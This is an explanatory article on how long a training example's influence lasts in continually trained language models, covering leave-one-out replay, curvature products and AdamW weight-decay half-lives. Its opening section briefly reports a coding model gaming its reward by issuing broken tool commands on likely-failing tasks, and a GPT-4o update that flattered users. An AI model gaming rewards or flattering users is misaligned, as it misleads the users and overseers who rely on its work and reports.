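# How long a training example keeps its influence on a continually trained model

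## What it means for an example's influence to decay

Data attribution is machine-learning research that traces a model's behaviour back to its training examples. Most of its methods assume a fixed dataset and a finished model. Continual learning, a neighbouring field, studies models that keep training as their data change, sometimes for years after release. Such a model trains on much more data after seeing an example in its first weeks, and it is hard to say how much of that example's effect survives, and even harder to measure it.

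A developer might update an assistant every night on that day's user feedback and find, after two years, that it flatters users, calling weak poems moving and shaky business plans bold. The cause could be last week's ratings, a run of generous ratings from the first year, or thousands of interactions across the whole period that each had a small effect.

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, runs something close to this hypothetical assistant. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the company trains its coding model on users' reactions and ships a new version as often as every five hours. (RL is reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring responses more likely.) This training has produced unwanted habits. At first the pipeline threw away examples in which the model issued an invalid command to one of its tools. The model could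 therefore avoid a penalty by issuing a broken command on a task it would probably fail, and training came to favour such commands. The model also drifted towards asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward never penalised it for code it hadn't written. In an account of an earlier model that it also updates through the day, Cursor called the practice unusual and said that most other providers train on static datasets or paid labellers' work and release a new model every few months.

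Flattery has a precedent too. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more eager to please. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) names a new reward signal, built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, as one likely contributor among several. The developer of the nightly assistant has more than seven hundred updates to suspect, while OpenAI had only one recent update to investigate.

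### Steps, checkpoints and changing data

A model of this kind is a long list of numbers, its parameters. Training takes a small batch of examples, computes a loss (a number that is high when the model's outputs are bad) and works out the gradient, the direction in which a change of the parameters would raise the loss fastest. A gradient step then moves the parameters a little way in the opposite direction:

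θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − ηₜ Σ ∇ℓ(θₜ, z)

Here θₜ stands for the parameters at step t, the sum runs over the examples z in the batch, ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss, and ηₜ is the learning rate, which scales the step. The parameters don't record which examples changed them. After a million steps, each parameter is its starting value plus a million small updates, and each update depended on the parameters produced by the earlier ones.

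A checkpoint is a saved copy of the parameters at one training step. A complete checkpoint also holds the state of the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into parameter updates. AdamW, the usual optimizer today, blends each new gradient with running averages of earlier ones, so the parameters alone do not determine the next update.

The assistant's data are non-stationary, meaning that their distribution changes over time. Early users paste in poems, later ones bring spreadsheets, and a redesign of the rating button changes who clicks it. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning in Transition*, describe the classical form of the problem as a sequence of tasks, each with its own distribution, in which the learner has little or no access to data from earlier tasks. Anyone who later wants to audit the model has the same limited access to that data.

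### Influence as a missing step

An example's influence on a model is the difference between that model and the one that training would have produced without the example. The traditional way to measure this, leave-one-out, is to delete the example from the dataset and train again. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) argue in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* that this method suits modern training badly, because its usual analysis assumes that the order of the data doesn't matter, whereas a large language model often trains on each example only once, at a particular point in the run.

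They work instead with trajectory-specific leave-one-out, a definition that they credit to Hara and colleagues (2019). Go back to the step at which training used the example z*. Take that step again without z*, keeping the rest of the batch. Then run every later step with the same batches in the same order. If θ_T is the real final model and θ′_T the one from the altered run, the influence of z* on a test item v is

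ℓ(θ′_T, v) − ℓ(θ_T, v)

A positive value means the example helped, because the loss on v would have been higher without it. Any measurable behaviour can replace the loss, such as how flattering a panel of judges rates the model's replies. Influence in this sense is always defined for one use of an example and one stated behaviour.

The age of an example is the number of training steps between its use and the model being examined. Its influence decays if, for a fixed behaviour, the gap between the two runs narrows as age grows, but later steps can also preserve the gap or widen it. Ground truth is the value obtained by carrying out the second run. An attribution method estimates this value without retraining.

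The best-known attribution method, the influence function, has no place for age. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023) presents it as an answer to a counterfactual: how would the trained parameters, and through them the outputs, change if the dataset contained one more copy of this example? The score multiplies the gradient of the test loss, the inverse of a matrix H that describes the curvature of the whole training loss, and the gradient of the example's own loss:

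∇ℓ(θ, v)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(θ, z*)

Every factor uses the final parameters θ, and none includes a step number. Suppose two users gave five stars to the same fawning reply to the same prompt, one in month two and the other in month twenty-three. The two records are identical, so they have the same gradient at θ and the same score, however much the model changed between those months.

Wang and colleagues showed this on a small network that reads handwritten digits. They removed a training image either from only the last pass through the data or from every pass. The influence function returned the same scores in both cases, and those scores correlated only very weakly with the effects measured by retraining. Rege (2026), in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, argues more generally that when a system's later data depend on what it has learned, influence should be attributed to an occurrence, meaning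 one item at one time in one state of the learner, because the same content at another time is a different cause.

### Three measurements that share the name of forgetting

The decay of an example's influence is different from the model forgetting it, but the two are easily confused, partly because "forgetting" is poorly defined. In *Forgetting is Everywhere*, Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2025) observe that decades of study have produced no unified definition, and that a learner can lose knowledge without any immediate change in performance.

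Some researchers measure performance on the training example itself. *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning* (2018) counts forgetting events, the moments when a model gets a training example wrong after getting it right. In *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples* (2022), Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues test whether, k steps after an example was last used, a privacy attack can still detect that it was in the training data. They note that such traces may stay detectable while accuracy falls. Their procedure compares a model that saw the examples with one that did not, so it comes close to measuring the examples' influence on how the model treats those same examples.

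Work on continual learning more often measures forgetting across a whole task. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) divides the model's score on a task after later training by its score right after learning that task, and subtracts the ratio from one. A result of zero means the model has lost none of its original score, and one means it has lost all of it. This measure doesn't show which examples the model's performance depends on.

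Influence on a chosen behaviour differs from both, as a model with two parameters can show. The model scores how warmly an assistant reviews a text, adding p if the text is a poem and w if it is the user's own work, so a user's own poem scores p + w. Both parameters start at zero. One user submits her own poem and rewards a warmth of 1. With half the squared error as the loss and a learning rate of 0.5, a single step sets p and w to 0.5 each, so her poem now scores 1.

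If later users submit only published poems and reward bluntness, a score of −0.5, then p falls to −0.5, while w stays at 0.5 because training on published poems doesn't change it. If later users instead submit both published poems and their own business plans, and reward a score of 0.5 for each, then p and w settle at 0.5, as they would have from any starting point.

| After long further training | Later data: published poems, target −0.5 | Later data: published poems and users' own plans, target 0.5 |
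|---|---|---|
| Score for her poem (1 just after its step) | 0 | 1 |
| Score for a user's own business plan (0.5 just after that step) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The plan's score if training had skipped her poem | 0 | 0.5 |
| Size of her poem's influence on the plan's score | 0.5 | 0 |

In the left-hand column, the model's review of her poem has returned to where it started, which is complete forgetting by the usual measure, but all of the model's warmth towards business plans comes from her one piece of feedback. In the right-hand column, the model reviews her poem just as she wanted, but her feedback makes no difference to any score. The business plan gets 0.5 in both columns, so someone who monitored the model's performance on plans as an old task would see no forgetting in either case and could not tell which history had occurred.

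Real networks share parameters between habits much less neatly, so the table's zeros would probably be small numbers in practice, but the right-hand pattern does appear in discussions of language models. Wang and colleagues give the example of an early text about quantum computing. It loses its influence if many similar texts follow, since they would have taught the same things, and keeps more if it remains one of the few on its subject. They distinguish this from catastrophic forgetting, the sharp loss of earlier skills when new training overwrites them, because influence falls most when later data resemble the example and so give the model the most practice at what it taught.

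### Why retraining cannot settle the question

Measuring an interaction's true influence on the nightly assistant would require going back to the checkpoint from just before the interaction, altering one batch, and repeating all the training since. Older interactions therefore require more retraining. An interaction from last night requires repeating one night of updates, while one from the first week requires repeating nearly two years of them. Testing one interaction from each of the last seven days would take 28 nights of updates in total. Testing one from every day of the two years would take 266,815 nights of updates, or about 731 years' worth, and the assistant has many interactions each day.

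Published ground truth therefore comes from small models and short runs. *LoRIF* (2026) reports 2,550 training runs of GPT2-small, a small language model from 2019, to measure the leave-one-out effects of 50 examples in a training set of 1,024 sequences. The experiment required so many runs because it repeated every comparison over 50 random seeds to average out noise. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) checked retraining on models of up to about a billion parameters. They also note that rounding and the non-determinism of graphics processors add noise to retraining. They found this noise small compared with the errors of the methods they studied, but the effect of one old rating on a large model could easily be smaller still.

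Other obstacles would remain even with a bigger budget. The replay needs every batch that came after the interaction, so one missing week of logs makes the test impossible for all older interactions, though newer ones can still be tested. If the company deletes conversations after ninety days, it can therefore test only interactions from the last ninety days.

Checkpoints raise a similar problem. Saving a new version every five hours for two years produces about 3,500 checkpoints, and AdamW's state adds two more numbers per parameter to each. A developer who keeps only some of them must restart from the nearest earlier checkpoint, which lengthens the run. If the developer kept the parameters but discarded the optimizer's state, the restarted run will differ from the original even if no example is removed.

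Users' reactions are also hard to reproduce. After skipping one interaction, the altered assistant would have replied a little differently the next day, and people would have rated those replies, but the logs hold only ratings of the real assistant's replies. Nobody can ask the users of two springs ago to react again, and Jackson and colleagues remark that simulating the person using a coding model is much harder than simulating the computer it works on. One can feed the altered model the recorded reactions instead, but Rege proves that the result can then have the opposite sign from the one that fresh reactions would give.

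### The inference from fading to recent tests

What remains within reach is the last stretch of training, where the logs and checkpoints still exist and the replay is short. This is the recent window. An auditor with no other option will test there, and a simple argument promises that this costs nothing:

1. The influence of a training example fades as training continues.
2. So old examples have too little effect on the current model to matter, and attribution can ignore them.
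3. So ground-truth tests on recent examples are enough to show whether an attribution is right.

The step from 2 to 3 is somewhat plausible. If the true influence of every old example is close to zero, a method that reports zero for all of them will make only small errors. But Deng and colleagues found that estimates get worse as more training follows an example, so tests in the recent window measure a method where it is most accurate. The step from 1 to 2 is more doubtful, because whether influence fades depends on the behaviour and on the later data. The poem in the table, for example, lost no influence over business plans however long training on published poems went on. Even where the influence of each old example has faded, the combined influence of seven hundred days of examples may still be significant.

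Researchers can also use the window without assuming that influence fades. In *A Snapshot of Influence*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) attribute a reinforcement-learning agent's behaviour only to the records in its most recent batch of experience. They don't claim that older experience has stopped mattering, but retraining takes too much computation, and tracing effects further back means accounting for how they changed the data the agent chose later. In *RL-IF*, which shares several authors with that paper, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) call this local view myopic. In a simulated lunar-landing task, they found that some samples looked harmful when measured over a short stretch of training but proved beneficial over a longer one.

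## How later updates shrink or preserve an earlier one

After the altered run skips the example, both runs train on the same batches. Those batches can change both models a lot without changing the gap between them. If one night's feedback lowers a parameter by 0.1 in both runs, the assistant behaves differently the next morning, but the old example has as much influence as before. The gap shrinks only when a batch changes the two models by different amounts in a way that brings them closer together.

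### The gap, one step at a time

Say that training used z* at step s. The altered run leaves out one gradient there, so straight afterwards the two sets of parameters differ by

dₛ₊₁ = θ′ₛ₊₁ − θₛ₊₁ = ηₛ ∇ℓ(θₛ, z*)

At each later step k both runs use the same batch, but each computes the batch's gradient at its own parameters. Call that gradient gₖ(θ). Subtracting one run's update from the other's gives

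dₖ₊₁ = dₖ − ηₖ [gₖ(θ′ₖ) − gₖ(θₖ)]

The bracket holds the difference between the two pushes. When the runs are close together, this difference is roughly proportional to the gap, and the matrix that relates the two is Hₖ, the curvature of the loss on batch k (the matrix of its second derivatives). Putting Hₖdₖ in place of the bracket gives

dₖ₊₁ ≈ (I − ηₖHₖ) dₖ

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves any vector unchanged. Every later step multiplies the gap by one such factor. A dot product with the gradient of the test loss then turns the final gap in parameters into a change in behaviour:

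influence of z* on v ≈ ηₛ ∇ℓ(θ_T, v)ᵀ [∏ₖ (I − ηₖHₖ)] ∇ℓ(θₛ, z*)

The product runs over every step after s, with later factors to the left. Wang and colleagues build on this formula, which they trace to Hara and colleagues' 2019 work. They also use it to derive the influence function that ignores an example's age. To do this, they average the formula over every step at which training might have used z*, assuming that the parameters, the curvature and the learning rate never changed. Over a long run, the products then add up to a single inverse matrix, H⁻¹.

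The formula describes plain gradient steps. With AdamW, removing a gradient also changes the optimizer's running averages, which affect the updates that follow, so an exact formula needs more terms.

The two-parameter model of poems and business plans follows the rule exactly because its loss is quadratic. The user's poem opened a gap of 0.5 in both p and w. A later batch of published poems has a curvature of 1 in p and 0 in w, so at a learning rate of 0.5, each step halves the gap in p and leaves the gap in w unchanged. After ten steps, the gap in p is 0.0005 and the gap in w is still 0.5. Once the batch also includes users' own business plans, the curvature in w is 1 as well, and each step halves both gaps.

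### The same age in different directions

In one dimension the factors are ordinary numbers. With a learning rate of 0.001, a curvature of 10 gives ηH = 0.01, and a curvature of 0.01 gives ηH = 0.00001. If ηH stays constant, this much of the original effect remains:

| ηH at each step | After 500 steps | After 50,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.7% | practically nothing |
| 0.00001 | 99.5% | 61% |
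| −0.00001 | 100.5% | 165% |

The last row covers negative curvature, where the loss bends downwards, as on the top of a ridge. Two runs on either side of the ridge move away from each other, so a small early difference between them grows.

If the nightly assistant takes a hundred steps a night, an effect in the first row halves in less than one night. An effect in the second row takes about 693 nights to halve, which is nearly the assistant's whole two years. Both could come from the same rating on the same day, since one gradient usually moves the parameters in many directions at once. Decay is therefore a property of a direction in parameter space. An example's age gives only the number of factors in the product, and their size depends on how sharply the later batches curve in the directions where that example moved the model. (Weight decay, a separate pull of the parameters towards zero,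 adds a little shrinkage.)

One example's influence need not decay as a simple exponential. It can drop steeply for a few hundred steps, as the effect disappears in directions where the loss curves sharply, and then barely change. Extrapolating from the steep part alone would underestimate how long the influence lasts.

### Why similar data erase an example fastest

Curvature comes from the later data, so the next thing to ask is which later examples produce it in the right directions. Wang and colleagues answer this with a standard approximation, the generalized Gauss–Newton matrix, which builds the curvature of a batch out of its gradients:

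Hₖ ≈ Σ ∇ℓ(θₖ, z) ∇ℓ(θₖ, z)ᵀ

Multiplying the gap by one term of this sum picks out the part of the gap that lies along the gradient of z. Each later example therefore removes some of the gap along its own gradient and leaves the rest unchanged.

A later update can shrink the gap left by z* only along the update's own gradient. Suppose, for illustration, that all gradients have length one and the learning rate is 0.01. If a later example has the same gradient as z*, each repetition removes 1% of the remaining gap, and 500 repetitions leave 0.7%. If the later gradient has a cosine similarity of only 0.1 with that of z*, even a million repetitions leave 99.5% of the gap's length, because they can remove only the small part that the two gradients share. Repetitive, unrelated data can therefore preserve an old example's influence almost perfectly, while varied data shrinks it in more directions.

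A later example counts as similar here even if its gradient points in the opposite direction, because multiplying a gradient by minus one doesn't change its term in the sum. Later ratings that penalize flattery about poems therefore erase the influence of an old rating that rewarded it as thoroughly as later ratings that also reward it. The model ends up different in the two cases, but the later ratings determine the result in both.

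Wang and colleagues turned the formula into a practical method called data value embedding. For each use of an example in training, they compute everything in the formula except the test gradient. A dot product with that gradient then gives the influence on any test item. They compute the embeddings backwards from the end of training. The last example's embedding is its gradient times the learning rate. For an earlier example, they start with the same product and subtract a share of every later embedding, in proportion to the similarity of the two examples' gradients. This subtraction explains their finding that an example's influence falls most when later data resemble it.

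One consequence of the approximation is easy to miss. A sum of this kind can never have negative curvature, so with reasonably small steps the method can show gaps that shrink or persist, but never the growth in the table's last row. (The influence on a single test item can still rise, if the part of the gap that disappears had been cancelling another part.)

### Early, middle and late data in a full training run

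Wang and colleagues applied the method to Pythia-410M, a 410-million-parameter language model, which they trained on 1% of the Pile, a large public text collection. They estimated each batch's average influence on the final model's loss on held-out text from the Pile. Influence was very high during a brief warm-up period at the start of training, then fell and stayed low for a long stretch before rising again towards the end.

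They explain this by the size of the gradients, which are very large in the first couple of thousand steps and shrink quickly afterwards. Early examples therefore open a wide gap, and later updates do comparatively little to close it because small gradients make for low curvature. Early examples still lose much of their influence, but they keep more than most of the data that follow. After the warm-up, gradients stay at a similar size, so an example from the middle of the run starts with about the same gap as one from the end but has many more steps in which to lose it.

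The scores are estimates, and nobody retrained the model to check them. They were calculated as if the optimizer were plain gradient descent, although the model was trained with AdamW, and they use compressed gradients from only some of the model's layers. Wang and colleagues also divided each score by the learning rate at that step to make the phases comparable. The normalized scores therefore describe how well an update of standard size would have lasted. The learning rate climbed during the first 2,000 iterations and then fell along a cosine curve, so it was small at the start and end of training. Removing a batch near either end would have a smaller effect than the curve suggests.

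The best support for the phases comes from a test of data selection, which should help more in phases where batches matter more. For each batch, Wang and colleagues drew twice as many texts as they needed and kept the half whose gradients agreed best with those of a validation batch. Selecting this way only in the first 2,000 iterations and after iteration 20,000 gave 96% of the improvement from selecting throughout training. Selecting only during the first phase, which took less than 4% of the training time, gave about half.

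The second result is more impressive, but the paper's numbers don't quite fit its claim that the early and late stretches together make up less than half of training. If 2,000 iterations are under 4% of the run, the run has more than 50,000 iterations, and selection after iteration 20,000 would cover most of it, which makes getting 96% of the benefit less surprising. The test also compares whole stretches of training, so it supports a ranking of phases but gives no evidence about the size of any one example's influence.

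In the run most relevant to a continually trained model, Wang and colleagues started from a pretrained GPT-2 and continued training it on the Pile. The late climb did not appear. It did appear when they continued on WikiText-103, a much smaller set of Wikipedia articles, for three passes, probably because the model began to overfit. Like the Pile run, the nightly assistant starts from a trained model and sees mostly new data, so there is little reason to assume that its latest examples will stand out.

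An example in the low basin can rank below a different text even when the test item is an exact copy of it. In another GPT-2 run, the test item duplicated a training text about a military video game. After the first pass through the data, the method ranked a passage about the history of war above that text, which had fallen in the low basin. The matching text came first only after the second and third passes.

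A newer measure seems to contradict the three phases. Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, avoid choosing a test item and ask how much closer each update brought the model to its final parameters θ*:

‖θ* − θₜ‖² − ‖θ* − θₜ₊₁‖²

They applied this to 18 public training runs of Pythia models. In the model with 1.4 billion parameters, the average contribution peaked around step 40,000 of 143,000. Few examples moved the model away from its endpoint before step 70,000, but 8–10% did so near the end. Literature was more prominent among the helpful texts early in training, and science and technology were more prominent later.

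The peak in the middle and the basin in the middle are compatible, because a step can make a lot of progress without having lasting influence. Suppose one parameter starts at 1 and halves its distance to 0 at each of ten steps. The first step removes about three quarters of the squared distance, far more than any other. If that step is skipped, the remaining nine make up nearly all of the lost progress, and the final value changes by only about 0.001. The first step is therefore the most important by Nishida and colleagues' measure, although its leave-one-out influence is very small.

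They acknowledge further limits. The score measures how parameters move, which may not track behaviour, and like data value embedding it assumes plain gradient descent. They don't claim that it establishes causation. The score also depends on which step is chosen as the endpoint. Moving the endpoint from step 143,000 to 140,000 barely changed the rankings, but moving it much earlier changed them markedly. A continually trained model has no endpoint, so an old update could count as progress this month and as a detour a year later, after further training has moved the model elsewhere.

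### Influence that peaks or changes sign

Under the product formula, an example's influence on a given behaviour can reverse even while the gap only shrinks. For example, an old rating might lower the loss on a test item by 1 through a sharply curved direction and raise it by 0.2 through a nearly flat one, so that it helps by 0.8 overall. With the first two values of ηH from the table, 500 further steps reduce the helpful part to 0.007 and leave the harmful part at 0.199, so the rating now raises the loss by 0.192 overall.

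Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) found in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* that one example's effect on another can reverse during training. They trained a small network to learn the features of eight living things. The network first learns to tell animals from plants, then mammals from birds, then dogs from cats. While it is learning the first distinction, training on the dog improves its predictions for the sparrow, since both are animals. Once it starts to separate mammals from birds, training on the dog makes those predictions worse.

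The measurement uses a Bayesian influence function, which adds random noise to the parameters around a checkpoint and records whether the losses on two examples rise and fall together. If they do, giving one example more weight in training should lower the loss on the other. The method doesn't require inverting the curvature matrix, so it can be used in the middle of training. By this measure, influence should spike midway through a transition from one way of solving the task to another, when the noise sometimes lands the model in the old solution and sometimes in the new. Part of the covariance between the losses then comes from switching between the two solutions, and this part is proportional to the product of their probabilities. The product is 0.25 when the solutions are equally likely and under 0.05 when one has a probability of 95%. The spike should be largest for examples whose losses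 differ most between the two solutions.

Retraining the small network confirmed this. Lee and colleagues removed the dog from the data for 100 passes at a time, starting at different points in a 10,000-pass run. Removing it hurt learning about the cat most around pass 3,000 and helped most around pass 6,000. They found similar patterns in Pythia models without retraining them. Tokens that repeat a sequence from earlier in the text began to influence one another more at about step 128, and this influence peaked near step 30,000 and then fell. Learning opening brackets at first helped the models learn closing brackets, and vice versa, but later hindered it.

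These results tell us more about when an example matters than about how long its influence lasts. The Bayesian measure gives the model's sensitivity at one checkpoint, and Lee and colleagues note that it works even for examples the model hasn't seen yet. In the retraining experiment, they added up the change in loss only during the 100 passes when the dog was missing, so the total doesn't measure what remained at pass 10,000. Still, the reversals are a problem for any method that sums an example's contributions over a whole run. Lee and colleagues warn that a large benefit at one stage and a large harm at another could cancel, making the example look irrelevant to both.

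### Forgetting by collision and by erosion

Curvature explains how old influence fades, but old behaviour can disappear for a simpler reason, which is that new data push against it. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*, study how one update on a token u changes a language model's confidence in an existing answer o. To first order, the change is the learning rate times the dot product of two gradients:

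Δ(o, u) ≈ η ⟨∇ log π(o), ∇ log π(u)⟩

where π is the probability that the model gives to a token in its context. Curvature does not appear. If this push is the same in the real run and in the run without some old example, the model forgets and the old example keeps all its influence, as the user's poem did over business plans in the two-parameter model.

Ren and colleagues distinguish two ways for new data to do this damage. One is a collision, in which a few updates conflict strongly with what the model already does because the model is confident of one token and the training text has another. They measure the conflict with an "energy", 1 − 2π(y) + Σπ², where π is the model's probability for each token, y is the token in the training text, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The energy is 0 when the model is certain of y and 2 when it is certain of a different token.

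Erosion builds up over many updates, none of which does much harm alone. In one example, a model trains on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems with worked solutions, and is then tested on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that it should answer with a single letter. Each worked solution makes openings such as "To solve this" slightly more likely. After thousands of these updates, the model starts to write an explanation where it should answer "B".

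The best evidence that collisions and erosion are distinct is that they respond to different remedies. Skipping tokens with an energy above 1.5 or 1.8 protected the model's general abilities from collisions and changed its GSM8K score by at most 2.6 points. It did almost nothing to reduce erosion, since the probability that the model put on the four answer letters hardly changed. Lowering the threshold to 1.0 blocked so many ordinary tokens that the model largely stopped learning the new task. Writing the new training answers in a different format from the one people would use with the model worked better against erosion. The drift then mostly affected the training format, and the model still learned the maths.

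When a change in behaviour comes from a collision with a few later examples, leave-one-out retraining could identify them. Erosion by many small updates is much harder to trace. If ten thousand cheerful replies each moved the nightly-updated assistant slightly towards flattery, removing any one of them would change almost nothing, so an auditor who tested them one at a time would wrongly rule them all out. Ren and colleagues also found that long training on one kind of text slows later learning from other kinds, which could preserve old influence for longer.

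Later data that resemble an earlier example erase its influence fastest, but they need not cause forgetting. *Formalizing Forgetting* (2026) derives upper bounds on how much a learner forgets over a sequence of tasks. The bounds depend on the amount of data in each task, the order of the tasks and the squared distance between the best parameters for each. If two tasks are identical, that distance is zero, and training on the second should not make the model worse at the first.

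### When the mathematics guarantees decay

An old example's influence must fade if the loss is strongly convex and the learning rate η is small enough for the most sharply curved direction. A strongly convex loss has curvature of at least some positive number μ in every direction and at every point, like a bowl with no flat places. Each step then multiplies the length of the gap by at most 1 − ημ. This bound involves no approximation, because the difference between the two pushes always equals the gap times an average of the curvature between the two runs. With ημ = 0.0001, at most 0.005% of the original gap is left after 100,000 steps. A developer with such a model could work out from an example's age alone when its influence is safe to ignore.

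Under ordinary convexity and with a suitable learning rate, the parameter gap between a run that used an early example and one that did not cannot grow, but it may never shrink because the loss can have flat directions. Feldman and colleagues (2018) showed in *Privacy Amplification by Iteration* that if training adds random noise at every step and publishes only the final parameters, the later noise increasingly hides whether the run used the example. They proved a limit on how much the final parameters can reveal about its use. This guarantee concerns detection, and the gap could remain in a single pair of runs with the same noise.

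Deep networks meet neither condition. As Lee and colleagues emphasize, these networks' losses have no single lowest point, and many directions are so flat that the curvature matrix has no inverse. In a perfectly flat direction the factor is one, so the effect of an early update lasts until the loss on some later batch curves in that direction. In a direction of negative curvature, the effect grows. A developer can reasonably expect most of an old example's effect to lie in directions that later batches often act on if the example is one of many like it, but less so if it is unusual.

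### Why the estimates get worse with age

The product formula approximates the difference between the two runs' gradients as the curvature times the gap between their weights. This is accurate only while the runs are close. Each step adds a small error, roughly proportional to the square of the gap and to how quickly the curvature changes. Later steps multiply this error by the same factors as the gap, so old errors die out in sharply curved directions but accumulate in flat ones, where old influence also survives. The formula is therefore least reliable for examples with lasting influence, which an auditor of a long-running model would most like to know about.

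Hara and colleagues derived an early bound on this error, which Wang and colleagues call very loose. Wang and colleagues' own bound does not grow with the number of training steps, but it rests on two strong assumptions. The curvature must decline as training goes on, and the learning rate at step t must be C/√(Tt), where T is the length of the whole run and C is a constant. Under that schedule, the learning rates add up to at most 2C, however long the run, which limits how far the model can move and therefore how far apart the two runs can drift. An assistant that keeps learning at a steady rate every night has no fixed T and no such limit. Even where the bound applies, it stays constant while the true influence may shrink, so the error can come to exceed the influence itself.

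In *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, Schioppa and colleagues (2023) similarly concluded that influence functions' predictions lose their value as training continues, because the parameters of the two runs diverge. This is consistent with Deng and colleagues' finding that errors grew with the amount of later training.

Research has also focused on recent examples because of the computation required. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolling* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) points out that following the product through every step of a large model's training takes so much computation that earlier work at scale covered only the last pass through the data. Such a method cannot estimate what would have happened without an example from the start of training, or from an earlier stage with different data. The paper's alternative divides the run into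 a few segments and describes the gradients and curvature of each segment by their overall distribution. This takes little enough computation to include early examples, but the result depends on how well one description fits a whole segment. For the nightly assistant, a segment that spanned the redesign of the rating button would average over two different kinds of feedback.

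## Weight decay and learning rate as limits on how long an update lasts

AdamW shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, whatever the batch contains. This weight decay gradually shrinks old updates in all directions, including those that later gradients don't change, where an update could otherwise last forever. A developer can calculate the rate of decay from the learning rate and the weight decay coefficient, without looking at the data.

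### How AdamW shrinks old updates

An AdamW step shrinks the parameters and then adds an update:

θₜ = (1 − ηₜλ) θₜ₋₁ − ηₜĝₜ

As before, ηₜ is the learning rate. The weight-decay setting λ controls the shrinking, and ĝₜ is the running average of recent gradients divided by an estimate of their usual size. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) describes λ = 0.1 as a kind of default for pretraining language models.

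Two steps from the starting parameters θ₀ give

θ₂ = (1 − η₂λ)(1 − η₁λ) θ₀ − (1 − η₂λ) η₁ĝ₁ − η₂ĝ₂

The second step has multiplied the first update by 1 − η₂λ, and a third would multiply both updates by 1 − η₃λ. After T steps,

θ_T = r₀θ₀ − Σ rₜηₜĝₜ

rₜ = (1 − ηₜ₊₁λ)(1 − ηₜ₊₂λ) … (1 − η_Tλ)

The final parameters are therefore a weighted sum of the starting parameters and every update since. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) call rₜ, the fraction of an update that remains, the cumulative weight decay. Wang and Aitchison had shown in *How to set AdamW's weight decay as you scale model and dataset size* (2024) that such a sum is an exponential moving average, in which recent updates count most and the weights of much older ones decay to zero. Its time scale is 1/(ηλ) steps.

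AdamW's running average of gradients acts over a much shorter time, spreading each example's contribution across several consecutive updates. At the common setting of β1 = 0.9, about 93% of a gradient's contribution arrives within 25 steps. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) found that a model's loss on a batch was lowest about 25 steps after training on it, and suggests this running average as the cause.

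### Half-lives at different learning rates

If the learning rate η and weight decay λ stay constant, the fraction of an update that remains after n steps is (1 − ηλ)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−ηλn). It halves every ln 2/(ηλ) steps. The last column of the table applies this to the nightly assistant, which takes a hundred steps a night, or about 73,000 in two years.

| Learning rate η | Weight decay λ | Steps until half remains | Steps until 1% remains | First night's update after two years |
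|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | 0.1 | 23,000 | 154,000 | 11% |
| 0.00001 | 0.1 | 693,000 | 4.6 million | 93% |
| 0.000001 | 0.1 | 6.9 million | 46 million | 99.3% |
| any | 0 | never | never | 100% |

The settings in the first row are typical of pretraining, and those in the third are typical of gentle fine-tuning. In the two-parameter model, one user's poem kept all its influence over business plans. With weight decay, that influence would halve every 231 nights at the pretraining settings and about every 190 years at the fine-tuning settings.

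For plain gradient steps with the same shrinkage, weight decay adds one term to the rule for the gap between the real run and the run without an example:

dₖ₊₁ ≈ [(1 − ηₖλ) I − ηₖHₖ] dₖ

In a flat direction, the gap shrinks at the same rate as the update fades from the sum. It shrinks faster where the loss curves upwards, and it grows despite weight decay where the loss curves downwards by more than λ. AdamW rescales the gradients, which changes the effective curvature, so its threshold is not simply λ, but the gap can still grow while the original update fades.

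### When the learning rate changes

Most training runs change the learning rate as they go. The sum of the learning rates since an update then determines the fraction that remains, because rₜ is at most e^(−λΣη). Bordt and colleagues state as a proposition that no more than a fraction ε remains after ln(1/ε)/(λη) steps, where η is now the average learning rate. For example, ten thousand steps at a learning rate of 0.0003 fade an old update as much as three million steps at 0.000001.

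The learning rate also determines how large an update is when it enters the sum, since each term is rₜηₜĝₜ. An early update at a high rate starts larger than a late one at a low rate, but it fades while the late one hardly does. As *Straight to Zero* (2025) notes, an update's share therefore can't be calculated from ηλ at a single moment. The two effects cancel exactly if 1/η rises by λ at every step, which makes rₜηₜ the same for every update in the run. Starting from 0.0003 with λ = 0.1, such a schedule would cut the learning rate to half its initial value after about 33,000 steps and to a quarter after 100,000.

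A similar cancellation appears in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), a controlled study of OLMo 2, an open language model. Checkpoints scored every 1,000 updates showed that each document's trace rose when the model trained on it and then mostly disappeared. Yet at the end of training, documents inserted once, early on, were as detectable as documents inserted late. The paper attributes the equal detectability to the learning-rate schedule and warns that another schedule would not produce it, though it cannot separate the effect of the learning rate from that of a document's position in the data mixture. An auditor who compared old and new examples only in the finished model would wrongly conclude that nothing had been forgotten over 45 billion tokens.

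Recent examples can even have less influence than older ones. Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, measured finished models' loss on each of their training batches, in training order. In one schedule, the learning rate fell to 1% of its peak after 70% of the run, and the finished model had its lowest loss on batches from before the drop. They then trained ten models with 610 million parameters, placing a block of text rich in computer code in a different tenth of the run for each. The model that received this block where retention was best, before the drop, ended with the lowest loss on new code.

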